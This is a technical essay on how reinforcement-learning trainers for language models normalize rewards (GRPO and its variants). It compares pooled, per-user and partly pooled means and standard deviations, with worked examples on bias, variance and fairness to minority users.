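# When reward normalization should pool across users and when it should separate them

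## How rewards are normalized and where users enter

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a person, an automatic check, such as running code against its tests, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Most algorithms first normalize the reward by subtracting an average and often dividing by a measure of spread.

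When rewards come from many users instead of a single checker, the designer has to decide whose scores enter that average and spread, as well as which answers. Users want different things from the same prompt, and even users who agree may score differently. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) describes how some raters compress a 0–100 scale, some stretch it, and some start from a higher or lower baseline than others, and it studies how to correct human ratings for these habits.

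### From reward to update

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution over the answers to each prompt. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, the trainer samples an answer, works out which change in the model's parameters would make that answer more probable, and makes the change in proportion to the reward. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, write the update for a prompt x and an answer y as

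(r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises it, r is the reward and b is the baseline. Without a baseline, and with rewards between 0 and 1, no sampled answer is made less likely. Good answers are only raised more than bad ones, and much of each update reflects which answers happened to be sampled. Subtracting the baseline makes an answer more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if its reward is below b. The advantage is the reward after this subtraction and any division.

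The usual baseline is the average reward that the current policy would earn on that prompt. Nobody knows this number exactly, so the trainer has to estimate it. Older practice trained a second network for the purpose, often about as large as the policy itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced that network with arithmetic. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt, called a group, and gives answer i the advantage

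Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

where m is the mean of the group's rewards, s is their standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of the answer receives the same advantage. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question; Zeng and colleagues put the number in large training runs at often 16 or fewer.

Suppose a group has four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.4. The squared distances from it are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

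| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.67 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

The policy moves towards the first answer and away from the other three, most of all from the fourth. The calculation here divides the sum of squares by the group size, four. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) also divides by the group size. Some papers, including *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), divide by one less than the group size. That would make the standard deviation 0.35 and the first advantage +1.44, but it would not change the sign of any advantage or the ratios between them.

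A second person with the same taste, but half the range and a higher starting point, might score the same four answers 0.85, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45. The mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the four advantages are the same as before. GRPO removes a scorer's offset and scale, provided that one scorer marked the whole group. Differences in taste remain, so a user who ranks the fourth answer first will produce different advantages. If a user gives all four answers the same score, every advantage is zero because every reward equals the mean.

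### Where the mean and the deviation can come from

The same formula works with the mean and standard deviation of any set of rewards, not just those in the group, and published methods use sets of very different breadth. In the table below, a cluster is a set of users whom the trainer treats as having the same preferences.

| Level | Rewards that enter | Mixes prompts? | Mixes users? |
|---|---|---|---|
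| One group | The answers to one prompt from one user | No | No |
| One user's history | All rewards so far for that user | Yes | No |
| One cluster's history | All rewards so far for the cluster's members | Yes | Within the cluster |
| A batch | All groups in one training step | Yes | Yes |
| The whole run | All rewards since training began | Yes | Yes |

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, compares group and batch normalization. They differ only in which rewards they use. Group normalization uses the rewards for K answers to one prompt, while batch normalization pools the rewards for K answers to each of N prompts.

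To track past rewards, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple, 2026) keeps a count, a running mean and a running sum of squares for each cluster, and updates them with every new reward. All rewards count equally, including those earned by earlier, weaker versions of the policy. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running mean and variance for each user and gradually reduces the weight of old rewards.

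The mean and the deviation can come from different levels. One variant in *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the batch's deviation. The documentation page *GRPO Trainer*, for Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, lists settings that subtract the group's mean and then divide by the group's deviation, by the batch's deviation, or not at all. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) tests those three options on reasoning tasks. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, similarly compares minibatch normalization (over part of a batch), group normalization and no normalization, and reports no significant difference in performance. None of these comparisons involved users, so they bear on the third column of the table but not the fourth.

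### Pooled, separate and partly pooled statistics

Pooled statistics are a single mean and standard deviation computed from all users' rewards, while separate statistics are computed for each user or cluster of users. Pooling provides plenty of data, but the resulting statistics may not describe any individual user. Statistics computed from one user's rewards do describe that user, but they are mostly noise if the user has given only six ratings.

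Partial pooling is the compromise between them. Raj gives it in its standard form:

user's estimate = ω × (user's own statistic) + (1 − ω) × (population's statistic)

The shrinkage weight ω (omega) runs from 0, which is full pooling, to 1, which is full separation. It is calculated from the data as ω = τ² / (τ² + V), where the between-user variance τ² measures how much users' true values differ and V is the sampling error of the user's own statistic. For a mean of n independent rewards, V is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of that user's rewards across answers. A user's estimate therefore stays close to their own mean if they have a long record or if users in the population differ widely. Zeng and colleagues and Han and colleagues use the same construction with prompts in place of users, but they report the weight on the shared mean, 1 − ω.

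The choice between pooling and separating users can matter a lot, as an example with two users shows. Suppose user A's rewards average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and user B's average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The averages are those Wang and colleagues give to a majority and a minority cluster when they illustrate their method. Each user receives an answer that scores 0.6.

With separate statistics, A's answer scores (0.6 − 0.8) / 0.1 = −2 and B's scores (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.2 = +1.5, so the policy moves away from A's answer and towards B's. If the two users are pooled, with equally many rewards from each, the mean becomes 0.55. The pooled variance is the average of the two users' own variances, 0.025, plus 0.0625 for the distance of 0.25 between each user's mean and the pooled mean. The total is 0.0875, which gives a standard deviation of 0.296, wider than either user's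 own. The reward of 0.6 then scores +0.17 for both users, and the trainer mildly encourages an answer that A found poor. An average answer, which scores 0 with separate statistics, now scores +0.85 for A and −0.85 for B. Partial pooling with ω at 0.5 would put the baseline at 0.675 for A and 0.425 for B, so the reward of 0.6 would again score negative for A and positive for B, though less strongly than with separate statistics.

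We can't tell from the figures why B's average is low. B may simply rate strictly, in which case separate statistics remove only the effect of that habit. But if the model is serving B badly, separate statistics treat the bad service as B's normal level.

### When the user is part of the prompt

The example is an argument against pooling statistics across users, not against ordinary GRPO, which does not pool users in most personalized training.

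A policy can adapt to a user only if it has information about that user, which is usually written into the prompt. In the film-recommendation task of Wang and colleagues, the prompt contains the user's sex, age bracket, occupation and list of watched films, followed by a question about which film comes next. GRPO samples its group from that prompt, so all the answers in the group are for the same person, and that person's preferences determine all the rewards. A's rewards are therefore never averaged with B's. The group is the narrowest level in the table because it separates rewards by both user and prompt.

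The papers that propose user-specific statistics sometimes overlook that a group may already belong to a single user. Wang and colleagues object that GRPO treats the rewards in a group as exchangeable, with nothing known in advance to distinguish them, when they come from a mixture of preferences. Yet their algorithm draws each group for a single preference and a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption in a formal argument. Their appendix defines the baseline of standard GRPO as an average over all users who pose a given query, and derives an error that grows with the differences between users. However, the policy in that appendix takes the user's profile as an input. If each group belongs to one profile and one query, the group's mean estimates that user's own expected reward, and the error does not arise. The derivation holds for groups that combine several users'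 answers to one query.

A trainer can normalize rewards by the mean and deviation of the user's history instead of the group's. Suppose user A, with a historical mean of 0.8 and deviation of 0.1, asks a difficult question on which four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. GRPO normalizes these scores by their own mean and deviation, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Normalizing by A's history gives −2, −3, −3 and −4. Training then pushes down even the best answer, because the question was harder than A's usual ones.

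Wang and colleagues state the relation exactly. Leaving out the small constant ε, and writing "historical" for the mean and deviation of the user's or cluster's past rewards:

historical advantage = (group deviation / historical deviation) × GRPO advantage + (group mean − historical mean) / historical deviation

For A's best answer, the first term is (0.071 / 0.1) × 1.41 = +1 and the second is (0.5 − 0.8) / 0.1 = −3. The second term is the same for all four answers because it compares this prompt with A's other prompts. It doesn't use B's rewards. Switching to a user's history therefore separates users no further than GRPO already did, and it pools rewards across that user's prompts. Switching to a cluster's history does the opposite of its stated purpose, because it pools users whom GRPO kept separate. Either change may still improve training, but separating users would not explain the improvement.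 GRPO can also weight users unequally, because its divisor varies between groups and affects how strongly each group moves the policy. This weighting doesn't involve comparing one user's reward with another's.

Users do mix when several of them score one group. Suppose the prompt gives no hint of who is asking, A scores two of the answers and B the other two, and each gives both answers their own average score. The rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the policy learns to prefer whichever answers A happened to score. Users also mix when the mean or standard deviation is computed over the batch or the whole run. A shared mean can flip the sign of an advantage, as it did for A's answer of 0.6. A shared standard deviation combined with each group's own mean cannot, because it only changes the size of the advantages.

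Fitting a single reward model to everyone's ratings merges them, and normalization cannot undo this later. The model's scores suit an average rater who, as Raj points out, corresponds to no individual annotator.

Approaches to normalization fall roughly into four groups. Wang and colleagues favour separate statistics for each cluster, and Zhang and colleagues favour separate statistics for each user. Hu and colleagues favour statistics from the whole batch because they consider a standard deviation computed from four or eight answers too unstable. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Bay and Yearick analyse, does not divide by the standard deviation at all. Zeng and colleagues and Han and colleagues support partial pooling across prompts, while Raj supports it across raters.

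## Theory: what subtracting a mean does

Nearly all of these methods subtract a mean from the reward, but they differ in whose rewards they average. This choice usually changes how noisy the training is, but not its expected direction. A pooled mean can flip the sign of an individual answer's reward, as it did when it led the trainer to encourage user A's poor answer, but such flips usually cancel when averaged over all the answers that the policy might have sampled. There are exceptions, and some of them affect users unequally.

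### Why the baseline drops out of the average

A policy's probabilities over all possible answers to a prompt sum to 1, so any change that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely by the same total. Statisticians call the direction ∇ log π(y | x) the score function, which has nothing to do with the scores that users give. Its average over the policy's own answers is zero:

E[∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇(1) = 0

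The sums run over all answers y, and the middle step uses the rule that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient divided by the value. Subtracting a baseline b therefore leaves the expected update as it was:

E[(r − b) · ∇ log π] = E[r · ∇ log π] − b · E[∇ log π] = E[r · ∇ log π]

Moving b outside the average is valid only if b does not depend on the sampled answer. It may depend on the prompt, the user, earlier rewards or other people's rewards. Zeng and colleagues prove the result for whole batches when each baseline is independent of the answer the trainer applies it to.

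The user is fixed before the policy answers. Subtracting a pooled mean, a separate mean for each user or a shrunken mean therefore gives the same expected update, as long as the trainer computes the mean from other answers' rewards.

Suppose the policy has two answers for each user and picks either with probability one half. User A gives their two answers rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and user B gives theirs 0.5 and 0.1. These rewards have the means and standard deviations used for A and B earlier. Let the policy have one parameter per user, the log-odds of the better answer. The score function is then +0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse one. A positive update to a user's parameter makes the better answer more likely, whichever answer the trainer sampled.

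| User | Baseline | Update after the better answer | Update after the worse answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Own mean, 0.8 | +0.050 | +0.050 | +0.05 |
| A | Partly pooled, 0.675 | +0.113 | −0.013 | +0.05 |
| A | Pooled, 0.55 | +0.175 | −0.075 | +0.05 |
| B | Own mean, 0.3 | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.10 |
| B | Partly pooled, 0.425 | +0.038 | +0.163 | +0.10 |
| B | Pooled, 0.55 | −0.025 | +0.225 | +0.10 |

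With the pooled mean, half of each user's updates go the wrong way, but larger updates in the right direction exactly make up for them.

### What a wrong mean costs

Zeng and colleagues measure the cost as the average squared distance between the reward and the baseline. If μ is the true mean reward, it splits into two parts:

E[(r − b)²] = Var(r) + (b − μ)²

No baseline can remove the variance of the reward itself. The other part comes from subtracting the wrong mean, and it equals the squared distance between the baseline and the user's true mean. The pooled mean of 0.55 is 0.25 away from both users' true means, so it adds 0.0625 for each. A's total rises more than sevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.0725, and B's rises about two and a half times, from 0.04 to 0.1025. Partial pooling with ω at 0.5 halves the distance, which cuts the added amount to a quarter, or about 0.016.

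The penalty is equal here only because A and B supply the same number of rewards. If A supplied nine tenths of them, the pooled mean would be 0.75. The penalty would then be 0.0025 for A and 0.2025 for B, making B's total six times what it is with B's own mean. Pooling therefore puts minorities at a disadvantage, because most of the added noise falls on the users furthest from the pooled mean. More data or smaller steps can average that noise away, but the minority has less data.

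This formula is a simplification. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the baseline that exactly minimizes the variance of the gradient, which is an average reward that gives more weight to answers with a larger score function. The penalty still grows with the square of the distance from the best baseline. Trainers rarely compute that baseline because it requires the size of every answer's gradient.

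When each group belongs to one user, ordinary GRPO already estimates the mean well. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare the gradient of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation to that of an ideal algorithm that knows the true mean for each prompt. GRPO's extra squared error is inversely proportional to the square of the group size, while the error common to both is inversely proportional to the group size itself. They consider the extra error negligible at the 64 answers per prompt used in *DeepSeekMath*. In the example, even a baseline made from a single other answer to the same prompt would add 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, less than the 0.0625 that pooling adds.

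### Two meanings of bias

Wang and colleagues object that shared normalization "systematically biases learning toward dominant preferences". In the case of the mean, they treat two different errors as one.

The pooled mean biases the advantage estimates but not the gradient estimate. Every advantage for A is 0.25 too high and every advantage for B is 0.25 too low, so the advantage estimates are wrong on average. This does not make the expected update differ from the true gradient of the average reward, because the error is the same for all of a user's answers and the score function averages to zero. Zhang and colleagues derive an error for groups that span several users, but it also comes from the baseline, so it does not by itself show that the expected gradient is wrong.

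The same distinction applies to the hard question on which A's historical mean gave all four answers negative advantages. The trainer pushes down every sampled answer, but the policy samples its most likely answers most often, and over many samples these pushes cancel, leaving the difference between better and worse answers.

A majority can still dominate training for two other reasons, and separate means fix neither. If nine tenths of the prompts come from A, the average reward that the trainer maximizes is mostly A's, whatever the baseline. If the prompt does not identify the user, the policy has to answer everybody the same way, and those answers will usually suit the majority.

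### When an answer affects its own baseline

GRPO's group mean breaks the independence condition because it includes the reward of the answer being scored. The consequence is mild. Let bᵢ be the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, known as the leave-one-out mean. The group mean is m = (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ) / G, and therefore

rᵢ − m = ((G − 1) / G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

The leave-one-out baseline satisfies the condition, so subtracting the group mean gives an expected update in the right direction, with its size multiplied by 3/4 for groups of four and 63/64 for groups of 64. Bay and Yearick point out that adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this constant factor.

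Including the current reward in a user's mean of n rewards multiplies the expected update by (n − 1)/n. This factor is 4/5 for a user with five rewards and 499/500 for a user with 500, so new users have less influence on the policy. Computing the mean only from past rewards avoids this problem. Within a batch, Zeng and colleagues avoid it by leaving an answer's own reward out of its prompt's mean, and the whole prompt out of both the batch mean and the shrinkage weight calculation.

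The leave-one-out mean fails too if the reward for one answer depends on the others in its group. For example, some trainers reward variety by adding a bonus to answers that differ from the rest. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean then changes the objective, because GRPO penalizes an answer for raising the rewards of the other answers. With two answers per group, both rewards contain the same bonus, so it cancels when the trainer subtracts the mean. At any group size, less than half of a pairwise bonus remains.

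Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions by training a model to reproduce the share of people giving each answer. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08. Subtracting a mean did favour the majority here, but because the reward depended on the group, separate means for each user would not have helped.

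### When the trainer discards unanimous groups

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same, since their advantages are zero, and samples others to replace them. Such groups are common with right-or-wrong rewards. Bay and Yearick report that they made up 44% of groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study the groups that are left, those with both successes and failures. For right-or-wrong rewards and a policy that succeeds with probability p, they prove that the average error in the advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is

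p(1 − p) · [p^(G−1) − (1 − p)^(G−1)] / [1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G]

The error in the advantage is negative when p is below one half, zero at one half and positive above it. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight, about 43% of groups contain only failures, and excluding them raises the average success rate in the rest from 0.1 to 0.176. This makes the baseline too high by 0.076 on average, and the advantages too low by the same amount. For an easy prompt with p = 0.9, the error is +0.076.

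Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little weight to correct answers on hard prompts and punishes wrong answers on easy ones too lightly. In the hard example, a correct answer has an expected advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9. That is almost exactly 7/8 of the true value, and the factor of 7/8 is a harmless constant that comes from including the answer's own reward in the mean. They also state that the error is zero when all groups are counted, including unanimous ones. However, their theorem concerns the advantage estimate, not the gradient. Unanimous groups add nothing to GRPO's update, so leaving them out does not change its expected direction. Yang and colleagues did raise one 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% by reweighting advantages according to difficulty, but the gain may come from the extra emphasis on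 hard prompts.

Discarding groups does more harm when the baseline comes from outside the group, as a user's historical mean or a pooled mean does. Eight failures then have negative advantages, which carry information that the trainer throws away. For right-or-wrong rewards, the fraction of the expected update that survives is

1 − (1 − b) · p^(G−1) − b · (1 − p)^(G−1)

If a trainer uses groups of eight and drops the unanimous ones, a user with a success rate of 0.1 keeps 95% of the expected update when the baseline is 0.1, but only 74% when it is a pooled 0.55. A user with a success rate of 0.5 keeps 99% with either baseline. The pooled mean therefore reduces the influence of badly served users on the expected update. It also reduces the influence of very well served users, who keep 78% at a success rate of 0.9. A trainer who uses a baseline from outside the group should therefore keep the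 unanimous groups.

### Categories that the policy chooses

In *Stratified GRPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for separate means for reasons similar to those for separating users. They train models that can call a search engine, sort the answers to a prompt by number of searches, and compare each answer only with others in its category. They call the difference between a category's mean and the overall mean "cross-stratum bias". Subtracting the category's mean removes that difference.

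However, the policy decides how often to search. If pₖ is the probability of category k and μₖ is its mean reward, the true gradient of the average reward is

Σ pₖ · ∇μₖ + Σ μₖ · ∇pₖ

The first sum improves answers within each category, and the second moves the policy towards better categories. Zhu and colleagues' theorem shows that only within-category gradients remain when each category has its own mean. Suppose that answers without a search succeed 20% of the time and answers with two searches succeed 60% of the time. With separate means, the average advantage in each category is zero, so the expected update does not push the policy to search more. Their practical method mixes in the overall mean, which restores part of the signal favoring better categories.

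*One Offset, Two Directions* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2026) tested both directions in mathematics training, with categories defined by solution strategies that the model had proposed. The baseline moved from the shared mean 30% of the way towards each strategy's own mean, or equally far in the opposite direction, which gives answers extra credit for belonging to a successful strategy. With the shared mean, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 65.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, at least once in 16 attempts. It solved 66.4% with the baseline nearer the strategy's mean and 69.1% with it further away. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a category's mean can contain useful information.

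Users are different because the policy does not choose who asks. Each user's share of the prompts stays fixed when the policy changes, so ∇pₖ is zero and the second sum vanishes. Using separate user means therefore loses no signal. This would change if the answer influenced who rated it. For instance, if long answers went to a lenient rater, a pooled mean would reward the policy for writing at length, while separate rater means would remove the rater's leniency from the comparison.

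### Reused answers and old averages

The identity requires answers from the current policy, but trainers often make several updates from one batch, and the policy has changed by the later updates. To limit the change, GRPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clips it to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that clipping stops further increases in probability for answers with positive advantages and further decreases for those with negative ones. A pooled mean that flips the sign of A's advantage therefore also changes which limit applies.

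At the first update all ratios equal 1, so clipping has no effect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that in later updates the expected gradient outside the clipping band can be nonzero even when the average advantage is zero. The effect is probably small in ordinary training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives bounds under which the correction from clipping is much smaller than the unclipped signal at practical settings.

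A larger problem arises when the answers come from an older policy and the trainer does not fully reweight them. The score function then no longer averages to zero, so the baseline affects the expected update. Lowering the baseline by a fixed amount adds that amount to every advantage, which trains the policy to imitate the old answers, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that this shift can be a useful form of caution when the old data cover only some of the possible answers. With pooled means, though, the shift would differ between users, and the trainer would push the policy to imitate old answers for A and move away from them for B.

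A user's historical mean has a related weakness, because it lags behind an improving policy. If A's average has risen to 0.8 but the historical mean is still 0.6, most new answers have positive advantages. The expected update is still correct with fresh answers, but the lag adds 0.04 to a reward variance of 0.01. Two baselines with equal noise can also lead to different policies. Chung and colleagues showed this on a problem with three choices worth 1, 0.7 and 0, using baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline. The policy quickly committed to whatever it had sampled when the baseline was low, and some runs settled on the choice worth 0.7. All 15 runs with the high baseline reached the best choice, though more slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) notes earlier suggestions that preventing this premature commitment may matter more than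 reducing variance.

By the same reasoning, a pooled mean would make the policy settle on a choice early for A, whose rewards are mostly above that mean, and late for B. The clearest failures Chung and colleagues report involve the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps when it samples an unlikely choice. They prove that the ordinary gradient converges in a simpler problem with two choices, so the danger for language models may be smaller.

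## Theory: what dividing by a standard deviation does

Subtracting a mean computed over the wrong users mostly adds noise to training. Dividing by a standard deviation changes what the policy learns to maximize, because it scales some users' updates more than others'. Dividing each user's rewards by that user's own standard deviation gives more weight to users whose rewards vary little.

### Why users with narrow rewards count for more

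Suppose that user u supplies a share wᵤ of the training data and has an expected reward Jᵤ under the current policy. Let μᵤ and σᵤ be the true mean and standard deviation of that user's rewards. The divisor is then the same for all of the user's answers, so it comes outside the average:

E[((r − μᵤ) / σᵤ) · ∇ log π] = (1/σᵤ) · E[(r − μᵤ) · ∇ log π] = (1/σᵤ) · ∇Jᵤ

The mean drops out because the score function averages to zero. Averaging over users gives

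expected update = Σ (wᵤ / σᵤ) · ∇Jᵤ

This is Theorem 3 of Zhu and colleagues, with users in place of their categories of answers. Users' shares don't depend on the policy, so the result differs from the gradient of the average reward, Σ wᵤ · ∇Jᵤ, only by the factor 1/σᵤ in each user's term.

Users A and B have reward standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. Each user's weight is their share divided by their standard deviation. With equal shares, the weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B, so a gain of 0.01 in A's expected reward counts as much as a gain of 0.02 in B's. The table applies four divisors to the earlier policy with two answers per user, where the better answer's reward is 0.2 higher for A and 0.4 higher for B. Partial pooling moves each standard deviation halfway toward their average of 0.15.

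| Divisor | For A | For B | Weight on A relative to B | A's average update | B's average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Pooled deviation | 0.296 | 0.296 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Partly pooled | 0.125 | 0.175 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Own deviation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without division, B's update is twice as large as A's because B has twice as much reward at stake. Dividing by each user's own deviation makes the updates equal. Dividing by the pooled deviation enlarges both by the same factor, so B's is still twice as large. That common factor has little effect in practice because most trainers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates by their recent size. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) points out that Adam cancels any factor common to all updates.

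In this example each user has a separate parameter, so the weights only affect how fast the policy improves for each. In practice, users share the parameters of one network. When a change that improves the answers for A makes them worse for B, the weights determine which user the policy favors.

Ordinary GRPO already weights users this way, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The formula then applies separately to each of a user's prompts, but only approximately, because GRPO estimates the standard deviation from the same few answers whose rewards it rescales.

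### Right-or-wrong rewards

Automatic checkers usually give a reward of 1 or 0, and so does a person with a thumbs-up button. If k of a group's G answers are right, the group's standard deviation is s = √(k(G − k)) / G. Each right answer has the advantage (G − k)/(G·s), and each wrong one has −k/(G·s). Bay and Yearick average the resulting updates over the group and obtain

update = s · (mean score function of the right answers − mean score function of the wrong answers)

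They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, the factor in front is s² instead of s.

In a group of eight answers, s is 0.5 if four are right and 0.33 if only one is. If the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally large in both groups, the second group's update is 66% as strong as the first's under GRPO, and 44% as strong without the division. Evenly split groups have the strongest updates either way, but the division makes the difference smaller. A single right answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split, but the seven wrong answers have only −0.38 each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes GRPO as giving nearly decided prompts larger advantages than evenly contested ones, which is true only of the one answer that differs from the rest.

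Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. As groups grow, s approaches √(p(1 − p)), and the expected update approaches ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, whereas the version without the division maximizes the average of p, as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) showed in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. The weight on a small gain in p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to GRPO's objective for that prompt, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10.

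The same formula holds for users if the trainer divides by the standard deviation of each user's thumbs-up record under the current policy. A user who likes 10% of the answers has a weight of 3.3, and one who likes half has a weight of 2. This helps the worst-served users, but a user who likes 90% of the answers also has a weight of 3.3.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) considers the effect on right and wrong answers separately. At a success rate of 10%, a right answer has an advantage of +3 and a wrong one −0.33. At 90%, the advantages are +0.33 and −3. GRPO thus strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly penalizes rare failures. Mroueh also proves that, under mild assumptions, an idealized version of GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model converges to a higher success rate than that model's.

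Small groups weaken the extra weight that the division gives to extreme prompts, because most small groups on those prompts are unanimous and produce no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate gets only 54% as large an update from eight answers as it would from a large group. It would need 69 answers to reach 95%, compared with 11 for a prompt with a 50% success rate. They also applied the formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured on an 8-billion-parameter model. With very large groups, the division raises the share of the total update that goes to prompts below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

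That simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own parameter. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of this gap may be due to faster learning. Since s is never above 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles the size of each update at the same learning rate.

### The case for not dividing

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the standard deviation. They note that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which scales all questions equally, while GRPO's divisor varies between questions. Removing that divisor restores the gradient of the average reward, up to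 a constant.

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In mathematics training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO without losing reasoning performance. The shorter answers probably come from removing the length division, but Liu and colleagues made both changes at once, so their experiment doesn't show what the standard deviation contributed.

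In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used GRPO, with and without dividing by the standard deviation, to train a 4-billion-parameter model to state the probability that perturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The model trained with the division was far too confident, although it guessed the more likely result about as often as the model trained without it.

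A small example shows why. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the model samples the predictions 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, the three rewards are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it doesn't, the deviation is 0.45, because the logarithm falls steeply for confident mistakes. GRPO therefore divides the penalty for overconfidence by the larger number. Averaged over both results, the advantages are:

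| Prediction | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 0.8 (true) | +0.023 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.021 | +0.70 |

Without the division, the best prediction is the true one. With it, the policy moves to 0.9.

The same arithmetic applies to two kinds of users whom the policy can't tell apart. Suppose that 80% of users mildly prefer the third answer, 20% strongly prefer the first, and the second is a compromise with the highest average reward. Dividing each user's rewards by their standard deviation gives the minority's strong objections less weight, and the policy moves to the third answer.

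### The case for one deviation for everyone

Hu and colleagues keep the division in REINFORCE++ but compute the deviation from the whole batch. Their proof that GRPO's advantage is biased assumes that the rewards for a prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ². If one answer's reward lies a distance e from the true mean, the expected variance of its group is

((G − 1) / G²) · [(G − 1)σ² + e²]

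An unusual reward therefore increases the standard deviation it is divided by. A group of four has an expected variance of 0.56σ² if one answer's reward is at the mean, and 1.31σ² if that reward is two standard deviations away. So an answer whose reward is twice as far above the mean gets less than twice the advantage, and changing the learning rate cannot correct this. In a batch of 1,024 rewards, a single answer hardly affects the standard deviation, so the distortion almost disappears.

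Contrary to another warning from Hu and colleagues, GRPO's advantages can't explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal. No member of a set of G numbers lies more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the set's mean, so the limit in a group of four is 1.73. The problem is that trivial differences in reward produce advantages as large as those from big differences. For example, rewards of 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501 have almost the same effect as 0, 0, 0 and 1. This limit doesn't apply when the standard deviation comes from outside the group, such as from a user's history, so a user whose past rewards varied very little could produce enormous advantages.

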